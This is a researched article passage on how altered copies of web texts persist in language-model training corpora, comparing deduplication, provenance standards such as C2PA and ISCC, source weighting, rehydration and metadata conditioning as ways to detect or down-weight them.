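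They also looked for near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times word for word, scanned 5% of the corpus for similar passages, and scaled up the counts. For each passage, they estimated about 4,000 further versions within 14 edits, each close enough to count for at least 0.6 of an exact copy, and more than 20,000 within 50 edits.

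Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens, a common further step, would still leave about 2,500 versions per passage that are within 20 edits of it. Removing near-duplicate documents does not remove these versions when the pages around them differ. An altered quotation in an otherwise new article is therefore likely to stay in the corpus.

Shilov and colleagues chose these passages because they were heavily repeated, so a typical passage will have far fewer near-duplicates. Many of the near-duplicates are also not altered copies in any useful sense. One of the study's examples is a set of Wikipedia articles on French communes, which use almost the same sentences but change the name and a few facts.

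### Comparing the members of a group

Deduplication picks out the few documents worth comparing from billions, which is the hardest part of finding altered copies. Most pipelines then delete all but one copy in each group, along with the evidence that the copies differed. A corpus builder could instead keep every copy, compare them word by word, and flag the differences.

Much of the software for comparing copies already exists. Olmo 3's pipeline labels each document with an identifier for its group of duplicates, and Duplodocus can mark duplicates in the data instead of deleting them. Alrashed and Orabona record which corpora contributed to each group. The missing part is a program that aligns the texts, like the ones programmers use to compare two versions of a file.

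Comparing each removed document with the survivor of its group looks affordable. MinHash removed about 2.9 billion documents from the Olmo 3 pool, so at 10 milliseconds per comparison the work would take about 8,000 processor-hours. The heuristic filtering earlier in the pipeline took about 1,030 hours on machines with 128 virtual processors each, or about 132,000 processor-hours, and cost about $11,300. The comparison would add roughly 6% to that cost, plus the cost of storing the extra text.

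Most differences would be trivial, such as spacing, menus and dates of access. The program could discard those and flag changes to numbers, names and negations. An insertion that also appears in groups about unrelated subjects is probably an advertisement or a site's standard notice, so the builder could remove it automatically.

Comparing two versions of a text shows where they differ but not which is right. A third version helps if its publisher copied the text independently. If two versions have "scanning electron microscopy" and the third has "vegetative electron microscopy", the third is probably wrong. But if fifty scraper sites copied one faulty page, their agreement is no more evidence than that page alone. Editors of ancient texts have the same problem, so they try to work out which manuscript each scribe copied from before giving weight to agreement between manuscripts.

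The builder can look for a correction notice, a dated version or the author's own page, and prefer the wording found there. If it is still unclear which wording to use, leaving the one disputed sentence out of the training data loses very little.

Templates would cause many false alarms. Every population figure in the articles on French communes would be flagged, although each may be correct for its own commune. Skipping groups whose members have different titles would avoid most of these false alarms, but would miss copies that a redistributor had retitled. Authors' own revisions would also be flagged, and for those the later version is normally better.

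Word-by-word comparison also works only on documents that share a group, so it would miss paraphrases and any pair that sharding had separated. Builders can recover partial copies more easily by measuring containment, the share of one document's text that also appears in another. The copy with its second half cut has a J of only 0.50 with the original, but its containment is 1 because all of its sequences appear there. Kocur ran a containment test on 2,944 sampled documents after deduplication and found that 180, about 6%, had at least half their text elsewhere in the corpus.

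## Do provenance standards reveal that a copy was altered?

Deduplication can match an altered copy with its original, but it can't show which one is the original. A provenance record could show this, because it is information, attached to a text or kept about it, on where the text came from and what was done to it. Several standards for such records exist, and they prove different things.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a 1,000-word report on a flood that includes the sentence "The dam did not fail." One redistributor reprints the report word for word on its own website, and another reprints it with the "not" deleted. The table shows what a corpus builder would learn about the two copies if everyone involved used each standard in its most common form.

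| Standard | What it can prove | Faithful reprint | Copy without "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash of the newspaper's page | The file is identical to the newspaper's | No match | No match |
| C2PA Content Credential | Who signed a file, and that it has not changed since | Unsigned | Unsigned |
| HTTP message signature | Which server sent the page | Valid for the redistributor's server | Valid for the redistributor's server |
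| ISO 24138 content code | Two texts resemble each other | Close match | Close match |
| Dataset documentation | Nothing about single texts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Every row shows the same result for both copies. The standards are more useful in combination, and one way of attaching a C2PA credential to plain text does tell the copies apart if the redistributors leave the credential in place.

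### Hash lists for datasets

A hash list gives a cryptographic hash for each item in a dataset, usually computed with the SHA-256 algorithm. Anyone who later downloads an item can compute its hash again and discard the item if the hashes differ. Carlini and colleagues recommended such lists to the maintainers of ten image datasets that consist of web addresses. Only two of the ten, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, and most people ignored them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked the hashes.

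Six more datasets then added lists of SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most widely used download program, but users have to turn the option on.

These lists protect against someone who buys an expired domain and replaces its images. A matching hash shows that the downloader received the same file as the maintainer, but not that the maintainer received the author's version. If a text dataset contained the flood report without "not" from the start, the falsified version would match its hash list.

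Exact hashes also reject harmless changes, and would have discarded 62% of the Conceptual Captions images that were still online in 2023. A perceptual hash, which gives similar values for similar images, would tolerate resizing, but an attacker can craft an image to defeat it. For text, an attacker could get past a looser measure just by deleting a "not".

A publisher could avoid some of this by hashing each sentence separately, after standardising spaces and quotation marks. If the flood report has 50 sentences, the faithful reprint would match all 50 hashes. The altered copy would match 49, and the mismatch would show where the change was. The 50 hashes would take 1,600 bytes, about a quarter the size of the text.

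Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare its pages with. They suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites, but an attacker could then falsify it on many websites.

### Why archived pages rarely keep the same hash

Web archives are an obvious place to look for an author's original wording, so a hash that could show an archived page is unchanged would be useful. In 2018 the television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with old blog posts, either on the blog or in the Internet Archive. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages, but it had no independent record of hashes to support its denial.

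In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a record would work. They chose 16,627 pages from 17 public archives, captured between 1996 and 2017, and downloaded each page 39 times between November 2017 and January 2019. That period is 422 days, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 442.

An automated Chrome browser loaded each page and ran its code. The researchers then computed one hash for the whole page, including its images and style sheets. They left out the banners that archives add and used the original HTML, where the archive offered it, instead of the archive's rewritten version.

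A stored page should give the same hash every time it is downloaded, but only 1,920 pages (11.55%) did. The other 14,707 (88.45%) gave at least two different hashes, and 2,670 (16.06% of all the pages) gave a new one on every download. About 40% gave a different hash by the second download, a day or two after the first.

The most common cause of a changed hash was a change in which files made up the page. One page's code, for instance, picked one of three banner images at random. Aturban and colleagues recorded only one cause per change and looked for this one first, which inflates its share. The next most common causes were changed file contents, requests that timed out, and files that were missing on one download and present on another.

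Some of these changes came from the archives' own systems. One archive used a Cloudflare service that disguises email addresses differently each time, so every page with an email address got a new hash on every download. In another case, the researchers requested a page with a missing image, which prompted the Internet Archive to fetch the image from the live web, so the next download included it.

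A few changes could mislead a reader. A request for a page captured in August 2008 first returned that capture, but six weeks later the same request returned a November 2009 capture with different contents.

The researchers attribute none of these changes to tampering. Their figures also cover whole pages, including images and code, so the share of pages whose main text changed is probably much lower than 88%. But the study shows why a hash would not have exposed the false name that archive.today's operator put into a stored page. The edit would have produced one new hash among thousands caused by harmless changes.

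Hashing the stored WARC files would avoid the problem, but most archives don't release them. Common Crawl does, so anyone can check that a page in its files is still the page its crawler fetched.

### How C2PA attaches a signature to text

A hash helps only someone who knows where it came from, and a digital signature provides that information. If a newspaper signs the hash with its private key, anyone with the matching public key can check that the newspaper signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

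The best-known provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It calls its signed records Content Credentials. In version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), each record, or "manifest", consists of a set of statements about a file, a list of those statements, and a signature on the list. One statement contains a hash of the file, which ties the manifest to that file.

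A manifest can also refer to the manifests of earlier files, so C2PA can record a chain of copying. An aggregator that cuts the second half of the flood report can record the cut, refer to the newspaper's manifest, and sign the result. However, a reader can check only the newest manifest's hash against the file. The reader would learn that an earlier signed version existed, but would have to find it to see what the aggregator cut. The chain also depends on every redistributor taking part, and the redistributor that deleted "not" has no reason to take part.

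C2PA was originally used mainly for photographs and video. Version 2.3 added plain text documents in January 2026, according to the C2PA announcement. Version 2.4 followed in April with three methods for text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* includes all three. Encypher sells signing services and wrote the text part of the standard.

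- On an HTML page, the manifest goes in the page's head, the part that browsers do not display, either in full or as a link to another address.
- In source code, Markdown and similar formats, a labelled block inside a comment contains the manifest or its address.
- In plain text, invisible characters at the end encode the manifest.

The plain-text method uses Unicode's 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally set the form of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte. To check the text, software removes the invisible characters, converts the rest to a standard form so that accented letters always have the same encoding, hashes the result, and compares that hash with the signed one. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, an open-source implementation, the method lets the credential survive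 copying and pasting, but the specification recommends it only where no other method is feasible.

This method can distinguish the two copies of the flood report if both redistributors paste the text with its invisible characters. The faithful reprint passes the credential check, and the copy without "not" fails. But the second redistributor can delete the invisible characters with a few lines of code, and its copy then appears unsigned rather than altered.

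Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) told Unicode's technical committee in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that C2PA uses variation selectors in a way that breaks the Unicode standard's rules. Unicode has abandoned or discouraged several earlier schemes for hiding information in invisible characters because they can interfere with search and display. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause these problems.

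### What happens to the credential on the way to a corpus

For HTML pages, the hash covers every byte outside the manifest. If a delivery network collapses some spaces or changes the style of quotation marks in the code, the check fails, as writerslogic's *c2pa-html* documentation explains. The hash also covers menus and sidebars, so the newspaper would have to sign the page again whenever its list of popular articles changed. If a redistributor copies only the article, the copy has no credential.

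Text extraction removes the credential too, because extractors keep the article and discard the head of the page. The flood report would reach the training corpus unsigned even if the crawler had fetched it directly from the newspaper. A builder who wanted to use the signature would have to check it on the stored HTML before extracting the text. But the specification's preferred method is to link to a manifest at another address, so a crawler that saved only the page would not have the manifest.

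Invisible characters can survive extraction, but they can also cause a filter to drop the page. A manifest of 8,000 bytes would become 8,000 invisible characters, which take up about 31,500 bytes in the usual encoding, five times as much as the article. Many corpus builders use a rule from DeepMind's Gopher model that drops pages whose words average more than ten characters. If the software counts the invisible characters as part of the last word, the average for the flood report rises from about 5 to 13, so the rule would drop the signed original and keep the unsigned copies.

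Publishers' use of credentials for text is hard to measure. According to C2PA, millions of users can attach credentials to photos, videos and other media, but that figure doesn't show how many articles have them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report from the month C2PA released version 2.3 of its specification, still described secure metadata for text as limited to formats such as Office documents and PDFs. Common Crawl's page index has no column for signatures, so corpus builders can't easily use it to find signed pages.

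The EU's AI Act may increase the use of signed text because it requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text in a machine-readable way. Constable and Hadley think this requirement may have prompted C2PA's plain-text method, and report that Microsoft would argue for excluding plain text from enforcement. Signatures added to comply with the Act would identify chatbot output. They might expose a scraper site that had a chatbot rewrite an article and didn't remove the signatures, but they would not identify the author's original.

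### What a valid signature leaves open

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that C2PA does not achieve its security goals. Their examples are images, but some of the weaknesses would also affect text.

The most relevant weakness is that an attacker can change the date of a signed file without detection. An outside service can add a timestamp to show when someone signed the file, but the signature does not cover the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. Someone who redistributed the newspaper's signed report could give it a later date, which would make a falsified version appear older.

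Programs that check signatures can also give different results for the same signature. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025, after a photographer showed that the camera would sign an AI-generated image. Months later, one program still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

Signatures can also fail validation as they age. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Under C2PA's specification, manifests with trusted timestamps remain valid indefinitely, but a corpus builder would be safer checking signatures soon after the crawl and recording the results. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.4 of the specification fixes none of the problems they reported.

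An attacker may not need any of these weaknesses. In its review of earlier work, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes attacks in which someone removes a manifest and attaches a new one with different statements. The redistributor that deleted "not" could do this under its own name. The new signature would be valid and correctly identify the signer, but it would not mention the newspaper. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

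A valid signature is also no evidence that a text is true. Ruwiki could sign its article that places the Kherson region in Russia, and the researchers who wrote "vegetative electron microscopy" in their papers could have signed them. Under its principles, C2PA does not judge whether provenance information is good or bad. Young and colleagues stress that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

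Proof of origin is, however, the right kind of proof for finding altered copies. The builder wants to know which wording the author released, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the author was right about the dam.

### HTTP signatures protect delivery

Two internet standards from 2024 apply the same idea to the delivery of web pages. RFC 9530 lets a server put a hash of the content in a response header, and RFC 9421 lets the server sign that header along with details such as the date.

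HTTPS prevents anyone from changing a page in transit, but it leaves no proof that a crawler could later show to someone else. If the server signs its response and the crawler stores the full response, a corpus builder could prove years later that the newspaper's server sent a certain text. The hash covers the bytes as the server sent them, usually compressed, so a crawler that stores only the decompressed page cannot check the hash later.

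The signature identifies the server that sends the text, regardless of who wrote it. Each of the two redistributors can sign its own copy of the flood report, and both signatures will be valid. Even if the newspaper signed its own page, the signature would not carry over to a copy, because the redistributor's server sends a new response with a new header.

Crawlers and other automated visitors, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, have begun to sign their requests with these signatures so that a website can tell a genuine visitor from an impostor. A signed request doesn't help the crawler check who wrote the page it receives.

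### Content codes find similar versions

The International Standard Content Code (ISCC) is designed to match files that differ. ISO's *Information and documentation — International Standard Content Code (ISCC)* (2024) defines it as a code built from several hashes of a file. Anyone can compute one without asking the author or a registry. An ISCC refers to the media file itself, whereas established identifiers, such as those for books, identify a work as a product, according to *The International Standard Content Code (ISCC)* from the German National Library of Science and Technology (TIB).

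For text, one part of the code is used to compare wording, and another is an ordinary cryptographic hash. The part for comparing wording works much like MinHash. The standard's reference software removes spaces and punctuation, splits the text into overlapping sequences of 13 characters, and computes 64 minimum hashes. The usual short version of the code keeps one bit from each hash.

In the flood report, deleting "not" affects very few of these sequences. If the text has 5,000 letters, the two versions share about 4,973 of the 5,000 sequences found in either, a Jaccard similarity of 0.995. Each bit of the code differs only if its minimum hash changes and the new hash happens to end in a different bit, which has a probability of about 0.0027. The chance that all 64 bits are the same is

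(1 − 0.0027)^64 ≈ 0.84

The original and the falsified copy will usually have identical similarity codes in their ISCCs. The cryptographic part will differ, but it will also differ for a faithful reprint in another file format. A corpus builder can use ISCCs to find texts worth comparing, but still has to compare the texts themselves to find out whether one was altered.

An ISCC cannot show which version of a text came first. A pre-publication summary from ISO (2024) states that generating an ISCC makes no claim about authorship or ownership, and the standard does not cover registration. A redistributor can compute a valid code for an altered copy. Matching translations requires another method, since the text code depends on wording. The ISCC project plans a separate code based on meaning, which could match texts across languages.

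### Dataset documentation

Documentation standards describe a whole dataset, so they would not show that one article in a million was missing the word "not". *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for dataset makers, including how they collected the data and whether the dataset depends on outside links that may change. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published a standard in 2024 with fields for a dataset's issuer, source, dates and licence. Such fields can show that one dataset came from another, but they don't trace the copying of individual articles. They could have prevented the loss of information about the children's X-rays that developers used in COVID-19 research.

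In a 2023 audit, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets used to fine-tune language models back to their sources and creators. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the licences listed were wrong. The audit covered licences and attribution and did not measure how often text was altered. But if hosting sites often get a dataset's licence wrong, their descriptions are weak evidence of where its text came from.

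The initiative's second audit, in 2024, examined the robots.txt files and terms of use of about 14,000 websites in three common training corpora and found a rapid increase in restrictions on AI crawlers. The audit covered permission rather than wording, but the two are linked because a newspaper that blocks a crawler may leave its redistributors as the crawler's only sources for an article.

The EU's template for summaries of training data, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires less detail than the dataset standards. Providers of general-purpose AI models must describe their main data sources, name their crawlers and state when they collected the data. They must also list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

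This list could reveal that a provider relied on a large mirror or fork such as Ruwiki. A small scraper site would probably fall in the unlisted 90% of domains, and someone who spread copies over hundreds of small sites could keep all of them off the list. Even for a listed domain, the summary does not give page addresses, the versions collected or the sites the domain took its text from.

### Checking unsigned copies against signed originals

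The main objection to relying on signatures is that most text has none. Content Credentials are optional, and most ways of uploading a file remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing signature may mean that the author never signed, that an extractor dropped the credential, or that a forger deleted it. A corpus builder who discarded every unsigned page would lose nearly the whole web, including almost all pages by honest authors.

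This is a strong objection to treating unsigned text as suspicious, but one signed original can still help a builder check any number of unsigned copies. If the newspaper signs the flood report and fifty websites copy it, the builder can group the copies with MinHash or content codes, check the signature on the newspaper's page, and compare every copy with that page. The builder can then find the copy that lacks "not", even though its redistributor never used a provenance standard. The signature also provides evidence of who released which version, which the retention rules in deduplication lack.

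C2PA's specification similarly allows for a "manifest repository", which stores manifests separately from their files and can be searched with a fingerprint of the content. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends such repositories for formats that cannot contain a manifest. A corpus builder with an unsigned copy could search for the signed original even if the original was missing from the crawl. The repository would need to offer the signed text as well as the manifest, since a hash alone would show that the copy differs but not where.

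The method still misses paraphrases and translations, and it could undo corrections. If the newspaper itself later removed the "not" after finding that the dam had failed, a builder with only the first signed version would restore the error in every copy.

Anyone can sign a text. If the newspaper never signs its report and a scraper site does, a rule that always prefers signed text will keep the scraper site's version. C2PA's trust list doesn't solve this, because it covers certificates issued to hardware and software products and doesn't record who wrote what. The corpus builder would still need to decide which signers to believe, and for which texts.

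## Does giving trusted sources more weight keep altered copies out?

Signed originals are rare, so corpus builders usually decide which text to trust by the website it came from or by how well it reads. Weighting text this way works well against a site that alters much of what it copies. It does little about one false sentence in a good article, because deleting a word can make a sentence false without changing the website or the quality of the prose.

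Suppose the flood report without its "not" appears on the newspaper's own site after an editing slip, on a respected aggregator, and on an unknown mirror.

| Method | Newspaper's site | Respected aggregator | Unknown mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain blocklist | Kept | Kept | Kept, unless someone has listed the mirror |
| Domain allowlist | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Quality classifier | High score | Almost the same score | Almost the same score |
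| Repetition of favoured sources | Repeated if the newspaper is on the list | Repeated if the aggregator is on the list | Used once |
| Link-based ranking | High rank | High rank | Low rank |

The faithful report would get the same treatment as the altered copy on each site, or almost the same from the classifier. These methods can favour one website over another, but not the true version over the false one on the same website.

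### Rules about websites

A blocklist drops every page from the domains on it, while an allowlist keeps only pages from the domains on it. Corpus builders mostly use blocklists for purposes other than keeping out altered copies. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus in more than 1,000 languages whose blocklist covers adult content. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) also dropped Brazilian web addresses because they wanted European Portuguese.

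A blocklist would work very well against Ruwiki. It would remove all 33,664 articles that its editors changed, and the builder would lose little else, since nearly all the rest are exact copies of Wikipedia articles. The builder would lose more by blocking archive.today, because some sources survive only there.

An allowlist requires someone to check websites, which is made more feasible by the small share of domains that supplies most of the text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, found that the largest 0.2% of domains supply 41.6% of DCLM, and the largest 2% supply 65.1%. But an allowlist of that 2% would discard about a third of the corpus, including many small sites that publish only their owners' writing. It would also admit any large aggregator that passed the check, including its occasional altered articles.

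Ratings of whole websites are also coarse because a site's reliability depends on the claim. A newspaper can be reliable on floods but poor on medicine. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, whose makers identify this as a core limitation of global source ratings.

Link-based ranking relies on other people's judgement of a site. Common Crawl ranks websites partly by how few links separate them from the rest of the web, and uses the ranking to help decide what to crawl. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. An unknown mirror does badly under both methods. But the text at a linked address can change, so a link from 2019 still counts in favour of a page that someone altered in 2024.

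Repeating a favoured source makes any errors in it count for more. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its copy of Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of its filtered Common Crawl text. An error in that copy of Wikipedia therefore got almost eight times the weight of an error on an average crawled page.

### Classifiers that score the text

The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu is typical. According to *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), the language model Llama 3 70B rated 410,000 web samples for educational value, from 0 to 5. The dataset's builders then trained the classifier, which needs much less compute, to predict these ratings, and kept documents with a rounded score of 3 or more.

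Removing one word from a 1,000-word report leaves its educational score about the same, even if the missing word changes the meaning from "the dam did not fail" to "the dam did fail". The score also doesn't depend on the web address, so a copy on the unknown mirror scores as well as one on the newspaper's site.

Such a classifier might catch cruder alterations, such as text from a synonym program, which reads badly and would probably score lower. A chatbot's rewrite usually reads well, and it could score higher than the reporter's original if it resembles a textbook more closely.

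### Repeating documents that had many copies

Some corpus builders give more weight to documents that had many near-duplicates. This is called "rehydration" because it restores some of the repetition that deduplication removed.

When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb2, they recorded the size of each group of near-duplicates. They then ran their quality filters and calculated what share of documents the filters removed at each group size. Documents from the group size with the lowest removal rate appear ten times in training. Those from group sizes with above-average removal rates appear once, and the rest fall in between.

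In French, the filters removed an above-average share of documents with no near-duplicates and of documents with a great many. The same pattern appeared in most languages that the researchers checked, so the extra weight goes mainly to documents with a moderate number of copies. An earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues (2024) increased a document's weight with its number of copies, up to ten repetitions for a document with more than 1,000 copies. Penedo and colleagues argue that this favours generally lower-quality text.

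Vinagre and colleagues built their corpus from 411 terabytes of pages stored in Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. They give larger groups more weight but cap the weight of very large ones, which tend to be spam or standard notices. The corpus stores these weights as metadata, so whoever trains a model can decide whether to use them.

Rehydration generally improved the models that Penedo and colleagues trained, but the size of a duplicate group is weak evidence that a text is faithful to its original. It often reflects only how many times a crawler visited a page. Arquivo.pt crawls some news sites daily, and removing near-duplicates within each of its collections cut 731 million documents to 148 million. Vinagre and colleagues attribute this to the archive crawling the same pages over many years. FineWeb2 combines 96 Common Crawl snapshots, so one page that stayed online for years can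 form a large group by itself and receive extra weight, even if it is an altered copy.

Rehydration can also repeat an altered copy many times if deduplication happens to keep that copy. Suppose five of 20 near-duplicates of the flood report lack the "not". According to Vinagre and colleagues, the Datatrove software library by default chooses at random which copy in a group to keep. If the builder then repeats that copy ten times, there is a one in four chance that the model trains on the false version ten times and never on the true one. Without deduplication, it would have trained on the true version 15 times and the false one five times.

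Drawing the ten repetitions from different members of the group would prevent this. At least five would then be faithful, because only five false versions exist. The software that Vinagre and colleagues released can keep every duplicate and label its group, so a builder could do this with little extra work.

### Agreement between corpora

Alrashed and Orabona count corpora instead of copies, because each corpus has its own filters and so gives a separate judgement of quality.

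They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each and scored them on a set of language tests, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

| Language | Best single corpus | All corpora merged and deduplicated | Only documents found in at least two corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |

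The matched documents beat the best single corpus in all three languages. Comparing them with the merged corpus is fairer because it isolates the effect of requiring agreement. That requirement clearly improved results in Arabic, made almost no difference in Turkish, and made results slightly worse in Hindi. Agreement is a reasonable sign of quality, and checking for it takes very little compute because deduplication has already grouped the documents.

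Agreement between corpora is weak evidence that a text matches its original. Most of the merged corpora come from Common Crawl, so two that agree may both contain the same page from the same crawl. If that page was already an altered copy, both corpora contain the alteration.

Some corpora are built partly from others. The largest overlap between two Arabic corpora is between C4 and CulturaX, at 9.16 billion tokens, or about a third of the text found in exactly two of the corpora. CulturaX draws partly on the multilingual version of C4, so a text's presence in both shows only that CulturaX's filters did not remove it.

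The absence of a document from other corpora is not evidence that it was altered, either. ArabicWeb24, the best single Arabic corpus, overlaps so little with the others that 94% of its documents remained after deduplication against them. A test based on agreement between corpora would reject an author's original that only one team collected and accept an altered copy that was widely crawled.

Agreement between copies is good evidence when each copy comes separately from the author. For example, many newspapers receive a news agency's report directly from the agency. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of accidentally altering a given sentence, the chance that two of them both alter it is one in a million, and they would still have to make the same change to agree. But if the second newspaper copied the first, the chance that both are wrong is about one in 1,000.

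This calculation does not work for deliberate changes, because redistributors can share a motive. Two Russian encyclopedias under the same law might both place Kherson in Russia without copying from each other. A builder can at least look for signs of a common source, such as the same inserted advertisement or missing paragraph, and count the copies that share them as one.

### Training with web addresses attached

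Instead of choosing between sources, a builder can tell the model where each text came from. Most corpora reduce documents to plain text, so the model has to guess the source from the writing. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this for a corpus drawn from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far)

Here f is the source, and the sum runs over both sources. The last term is the model's estimate of the source. An altered copy of a newspaper article keeps the newspaper's style, so a model would probably attribute the copy's false sentence to the newspaper. If the builder supplies f, the model no longer has to infer the source and could learn to treat the newspaper and the mirror differently.

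Gao and colleagues tested a simple version called metadata conditioning. They put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score.

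When the researchers replaced each domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%, so the names did not need to mean anything. The model apparently benefits from labels that show which documents share a source, and learns what the source is like from the documents themselves. This would not help much against a mirror like Ruwiki, because almost all of its text comes from Wikipedia and the model would learn little that distinguishes the two.

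Labels can also change a trained model's answers. Gao and colleagues' model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site was placed before the question, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

Later studies support the training benefit but show its limits. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses, quality scores and topic labels, and found that only addresses sped up training. Fan and colleagues later found that a more finely graded quality score worked about as well as an address. With either one, 60 billion tokens of training matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training, but using both gave no further gain. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels can hurt performance on short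 prompts, because the model gets less practice at inferring what kind of text it is reading.

At least one large open model already uses such labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) labeled each training example with its content type, language, domain and source.

The most careful follow-up tested facts that differ between countries, such as when the school year starts. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles with and without labels giving the web address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, asking each one about two countries. The three-billion-parameter model trained with labels shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of cases, compared with 21.4% for the model trained without them. For the one-billion-parameter models, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

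These gains are small and come from single training runs. In a separate test of how well the models predicted unseen news text, the web address alone gave nearly all the benefit. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend keeping such information in corpora. That would also make altered copies easier to trace.

None of these experiments included altered copies. They show that models can use a source label, but not that a label stops a model from learning a false sentence.

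### Do models learn which sources to trust?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that labels can help a model learn more from useful text. They trained small models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was about people who appeared 100 times each, and the rest, the "junk", was about people who rarely appeared more than once. The junk cut the knowledge that the models stored about the first group by up to a factor of 20, but only by a factor of two when a special token preceded each of that group's biographies. Because the junk was rarely repeated rather than false, the experiment doesn't show whether labels help a model favor true text.

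*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) deals more directly with truth. The researchers gave famous people made-up names and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about "xyz". Each statement began with one of two random tags, one used only for statements that fitted the answers and the other only for statements that did not.

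The researchers then trained the model on new statements with one tag or the other, but without questions. The model learned more from the statements with the reliable tag, although nothing in this stage rewarded it for doing so. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs.

Less encouragingly, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom a made-up name referred to, it did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this. The data were also artificial, so it is unclear how strong the effect would be in ordinary training.

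Learned trust could make a respected aggregator's rare errors more harmful. In another version of the experiment, statements with the reliable tag were true for 95% of people, and statements with the unreliable tag were false for 95%. The model learned the false statements tagged reliable better than the true statements tagged unreliable. If this carries over to real corpora, the false sentence in the flood report would do more harm on the aggregator than on the unknown mirror.

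Labeling a text as false may not work either. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents that contained false claims and clear signs that those claims were false. The models still came to treat the claims as true, and the signs weakened this effect only for the most egregious claims.

Models have related problems with sources in a prompt, where they can see both texts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers told models to ignore an unreliable source when writing a summary, but the source still influenced about 29% of the summaries by GPT-4o, now an old model. Neither study concerns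 training, but if repetition has a similar effect there, many copies of an altered text could outweigh one trusted original.

### When publishers block crawlers

Source weighting can favour the original only if the crawler can reach it, and more publishers now block crawlers. The Data Provenance Initiative's 2024 audit found that, within about a year, robots.txt files had fully restricted more than 5% of the text in C4 and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on websites new to its network.

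Some publishers block archives too. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, cites Wired's count of 241 sites that block the Internet Archive's crawler, 23 of which belong to news organisations. The publishers fear that AI companies will get around blocks on publishers' sites by taking the articles from the archive.

The 321 copies of retracted articles that Davis found were all on websites other than the publishers' own, so excluding every publisher's domain would have removed none of them. NewsGuard found content farms rewriting stories from The New York Times and CNN, and those sites would remain in a corpus that excluded both outlets.

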